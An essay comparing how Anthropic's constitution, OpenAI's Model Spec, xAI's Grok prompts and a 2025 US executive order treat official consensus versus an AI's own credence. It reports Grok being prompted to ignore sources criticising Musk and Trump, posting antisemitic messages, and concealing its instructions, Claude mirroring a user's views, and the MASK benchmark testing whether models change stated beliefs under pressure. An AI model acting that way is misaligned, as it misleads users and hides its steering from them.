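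Under a clause about tarot, Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. By the same reasoning, if a parent asks what the CDC recommends, Claude can just report the recommendation. But if she asks whether a vaccine is safe, her question isn't limited to the CDC's view, so an answer that adopted that view without saying so would mislead her.

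Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of actively promoting its own views. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could make opinion more uniform and people more dependent on AI. This wariness is compatible with calibration if Claude forms its own view, gives it when it is relevant, and helps users weigh the evidence instead of pressing them to agree. Anthropic says explicitly that Claude may still share views and call claims false.

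By default, Claude is reticent about its opinions on contested political topics, such as abortion, but it should still be factually accurate when the subject is politically sensitive. If a user asks whether a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment, Claude can give a probability, but if the user asks whether Congress should pass one, Claude should normally set out the arguments and keep its opinion to itself.

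Two of Anthropic's rules for Claude are in tension when experts disagree about a politically charged factual question, such as how puberty blockers affect mental health. Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical consensus is lacking, but it also condemns deliberately vague answers as "epistemic cowardice". An assistant that only listed the institutions' positions would follow the first rule but might break the second. It could follow both by adding that the studies are weak and have barely changed its credence, although people on either side may hear that as support for their opponents.

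Some of the relevant rules may not be public. Anthropic gives Claude guidelines that are more specific than its constitution, such as guidance on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. It may use some guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. A guideline on search results could largely determine how much Claude relies on an agency's website. The constitution requires all such guidelines to be consistent with it, but outsiders can't check this for guidelines they haven't seen.

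Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, welcomes the calibration clause and considers it "a big deal" to tell an AI not to defer automatically to official opinion. He still finds that Claude sometimes mirrors his own views, which no clause about official bodies would prevent. He also quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance and technology, who recalls that several large firms, which he doesn't name, considered a similar position a few years ago and explicitly rejected it because the authorities threatened to shut them down. If McKenzie is right, a developer's deference to official bodies may reflect its legal risk more than how reliable it thinks they are.

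Other critics doubt that reticence is neutral. An essay in Lawfare compares reticence to the political liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different worldviews could share. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics isn't fully neutral. For factual questions, it matters who decides which topics are too political for Claude to give an opinion on. If vaccine safety became one of them, Claude would withhold a credence that the evidence strongly supports.

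In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany objects that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, partly answers this by explaining that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible replies. The explanation doesn't show how much any one clause affects Claude's behaviour.

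### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the first edition's defaults. Under this default, ChatGPT should describe the significant views on a question, particularly those that reliable sources support, and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. It should give each view attention according to how common it is and how good its evidence is.

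This is a form of blending, but it produces an amount of space instead of a probability. Suppose ChatGPT has 200 words for the stroke drug. Following the specialists' nine-to-one split, it would give 180 words to the case for the drug and 20 to the case against. Following its own credence of 0.6, it would give them 120 and 80. If it settled on 150 and 50, the patient could not tell how much weight it had given the specialists' split. The rule gives even less guidance when prevalence and evidence conflict, as they did for stomach ulcers in 1990.

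OpenAI at first had trouble even with well-established facts, which shouldn't need this balancing. In a worked example from 2024, a user insists that the Earth is flat. OpenAI's preferred reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that ChatGPT wasn't there to persuade anyone. The reply it marked as worse mentioned the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. OpenAI added that it was still working out the right balance. The preferred reply fits none of the four reporting policies, because it gives neither the consensus nor a credence. The example illustrated a default called "Don't try to change anyone's mind", a heading OpenAI dropped in 2025.

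In its 2025 rules, OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to lie, which it says includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. If the hospital records had counted strongly against the stroke drug, an assistant that had read them and reported only the specialists' view would have broken this rule. The records in the example slightly support the drug, so leaving them out might be acceptable.

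ChatGPT should also express uncertainty, usually in words, but with numbers when the user asks for them or would find them useful. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. This ranking gives the assistant a reason to be calibrated, provided that graders know which answers are right. On a disputed question, they may rely on official guidance instead.

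Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both objectivity and not lying as "user-level" rules, which are defaults that a developer or user can override. A company that builds a health chatbot on an OpenAI model could instruct it to give only the official position. Anthropic also lets businesses switch off some defaults, including balanced perspectives on controversial topics, but it doesn't let them use Claude to deceive users in ways that could harm those users.

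A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* wanted OpenAI to commit to publishing the full spec in future, since otherwise it could start keeping the real one secret without breaking any promise. The commenter also wanted to see the rules for models OpenAI uses internally. Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* quotes a 2026 comment on Anthropic's constitution by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who wrote that transparency about such documents would become increasingly important. Wolfe welcomed Anthropic's document but made no commitment about OpenAI's own.

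### xAI's prompts for Grok

xAI's published rules are mostly system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and xAI changed Grok's repeatedly in 2025.

In February, users found that Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that one critic feared xAI could become a propaganda arm of the US government, for which Musk was then working. xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied, in a post reproduced by Willison, that an employee had made the change without confirming it with anyone. He added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

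In May, another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI began to publish its prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of a Verge article, reports that the prompts described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Taken literally, this instruction is hard to disagree with, because it rules out only blind deference. An assistant could follow it and still side with the experts on nearly every question, provided it had first considered how reliable they were.

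By July the wording was more specific. Besides the presumption of media bias described earlier, xAI told Grok not to avoid making politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, xAI removed that instruction from the prompt for Grok's X account. But *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, an unofficial copy of another Grok prompt, still contains a version of it, which requires "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That prompt also extends the presumption of bias to X users.

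Presuming that a source is biased doesn't settle how much the assistant should discount it. Suppose that when a drug has failed, a newspaper reports a failure 90 per cent of the time, and when it hasn't, the newspaper still reports a failure 30 per cent of the time. The newspaper is biased towards bad news, but its report of a failure still triples the odds that the drug failed. Under the copied prompt, Grok is also not to mention its instructions unless the user explicitly asks.

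After users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions, xAI added the line about "independent analysis" that Willison recorded. That line is the clearest instruction in these texts for an assistant to report its own credence. It can't make the analysis independent, because a model could follow the instruction by repeating the most common view in its training text and calling that view its own.

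The published prompts were also incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on an instruction to Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison couldn't find that instruction in the history of the published prompts. xAI attributed the problem to a change in code that ran before the prompt reached the model. Willison urged the company to publish new prompts automatically, since its manual process wasn't working.

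### The US order and memorandum

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to models that federal agencies buy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December memorandum by the budget office's director, Russell Vought (2025), explains how agencies should carry out the order.

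The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

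The truth-seeking principle doesn't mention expert consensus or official positions, so what it requires depends on what counts as reliable information. If federal web pages count, the CDC's conflicting statements about vaccines and autism are contradictory reliable information, and a model must acknowledge uncertainty. If the term means the studies themselves, a model should say that research has found strong evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The memorandum doesn't settle which reading is correct, but America.gov, which it presumably covers, gave an answer that fits the first.

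The neutrality principle comes close to a rule against laundering, because it lets a developer build in an ideological judgement only if users can find out about it. But it covers only ideology, so an assistant that presented an agency's factual claim as its own assessment would probably not breach it. It is also unclear how easy the judgement must be to find. xAI could argue that the presumption of media bias in Grok's prompt is readily accessible because the prompt is on GitHub, even though few users will look there.

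The memorandum mostly sets documentation requirements. At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for system prompts, particularly any that govern what the model does when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and for features that make it cite its sources. An agency could use these provisions to find out which reporting policy a model follows. Agencies may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The list omits changes made to satisfy the federal government itself, although American users might most want to know about those.

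Vendors can lose their contracts if they refuse to correct violations, a risk that Axios emphasises in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). A vendor could decide that it is safest to match the views of the officials who would judge a complaint. The memorandum doesn't call for this, and Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, says its requirements are about transparency. In May 2026, the Department of Energy told its buyers in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) that agencies must enforce both principles when they purchase models. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

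### What the published tests measure

OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models followed the spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed some of the improvement to changes in the spec. This general score doesn't show whether a model tells users which claims are consensus and which are its own judgement.

More specific tests have concentrated on politics. In October 2025 OpenAI published one with about 500 questions on 100 topics. One of the faults it measured was a model presenting a political opinion as its own instead of attributing it to someone. This tests whether a model makes clear whose view it is giving, but for opinions, not facts. It also covers only one kind of misattribution, so a model that attributed everything to official bodies would do well even if its own assessment of the evidence was quite different.

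A month later Anthropic published a test of how evenly models treat opposing political perspectives, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that requested the same task from each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent, Grok 4 96 per cent and GPT-5 89 per cent. Even treatment is a reasonable goal when a user asks for a persuasive essay, but a calibrated assistant should not make both answers to a factual question sound equally likely when the evidence strongly favours one.

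MASK, a benchmark that outside researchers released in 2025, comes closer to testing whether an assistant reports its own judgement. It uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. A model fails if it contradicts its earlier answer, whether or not that answer was true. But the model may have absorbed an agency's position in training, and it would pass by giving that position both times.

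Under the budget office's memorandum, agencies can ask vendors for scores on honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions. They could therefore ask whether a model's reading of the same studies changes when an invented agency reverses its conclusion, but nothing requires them to.
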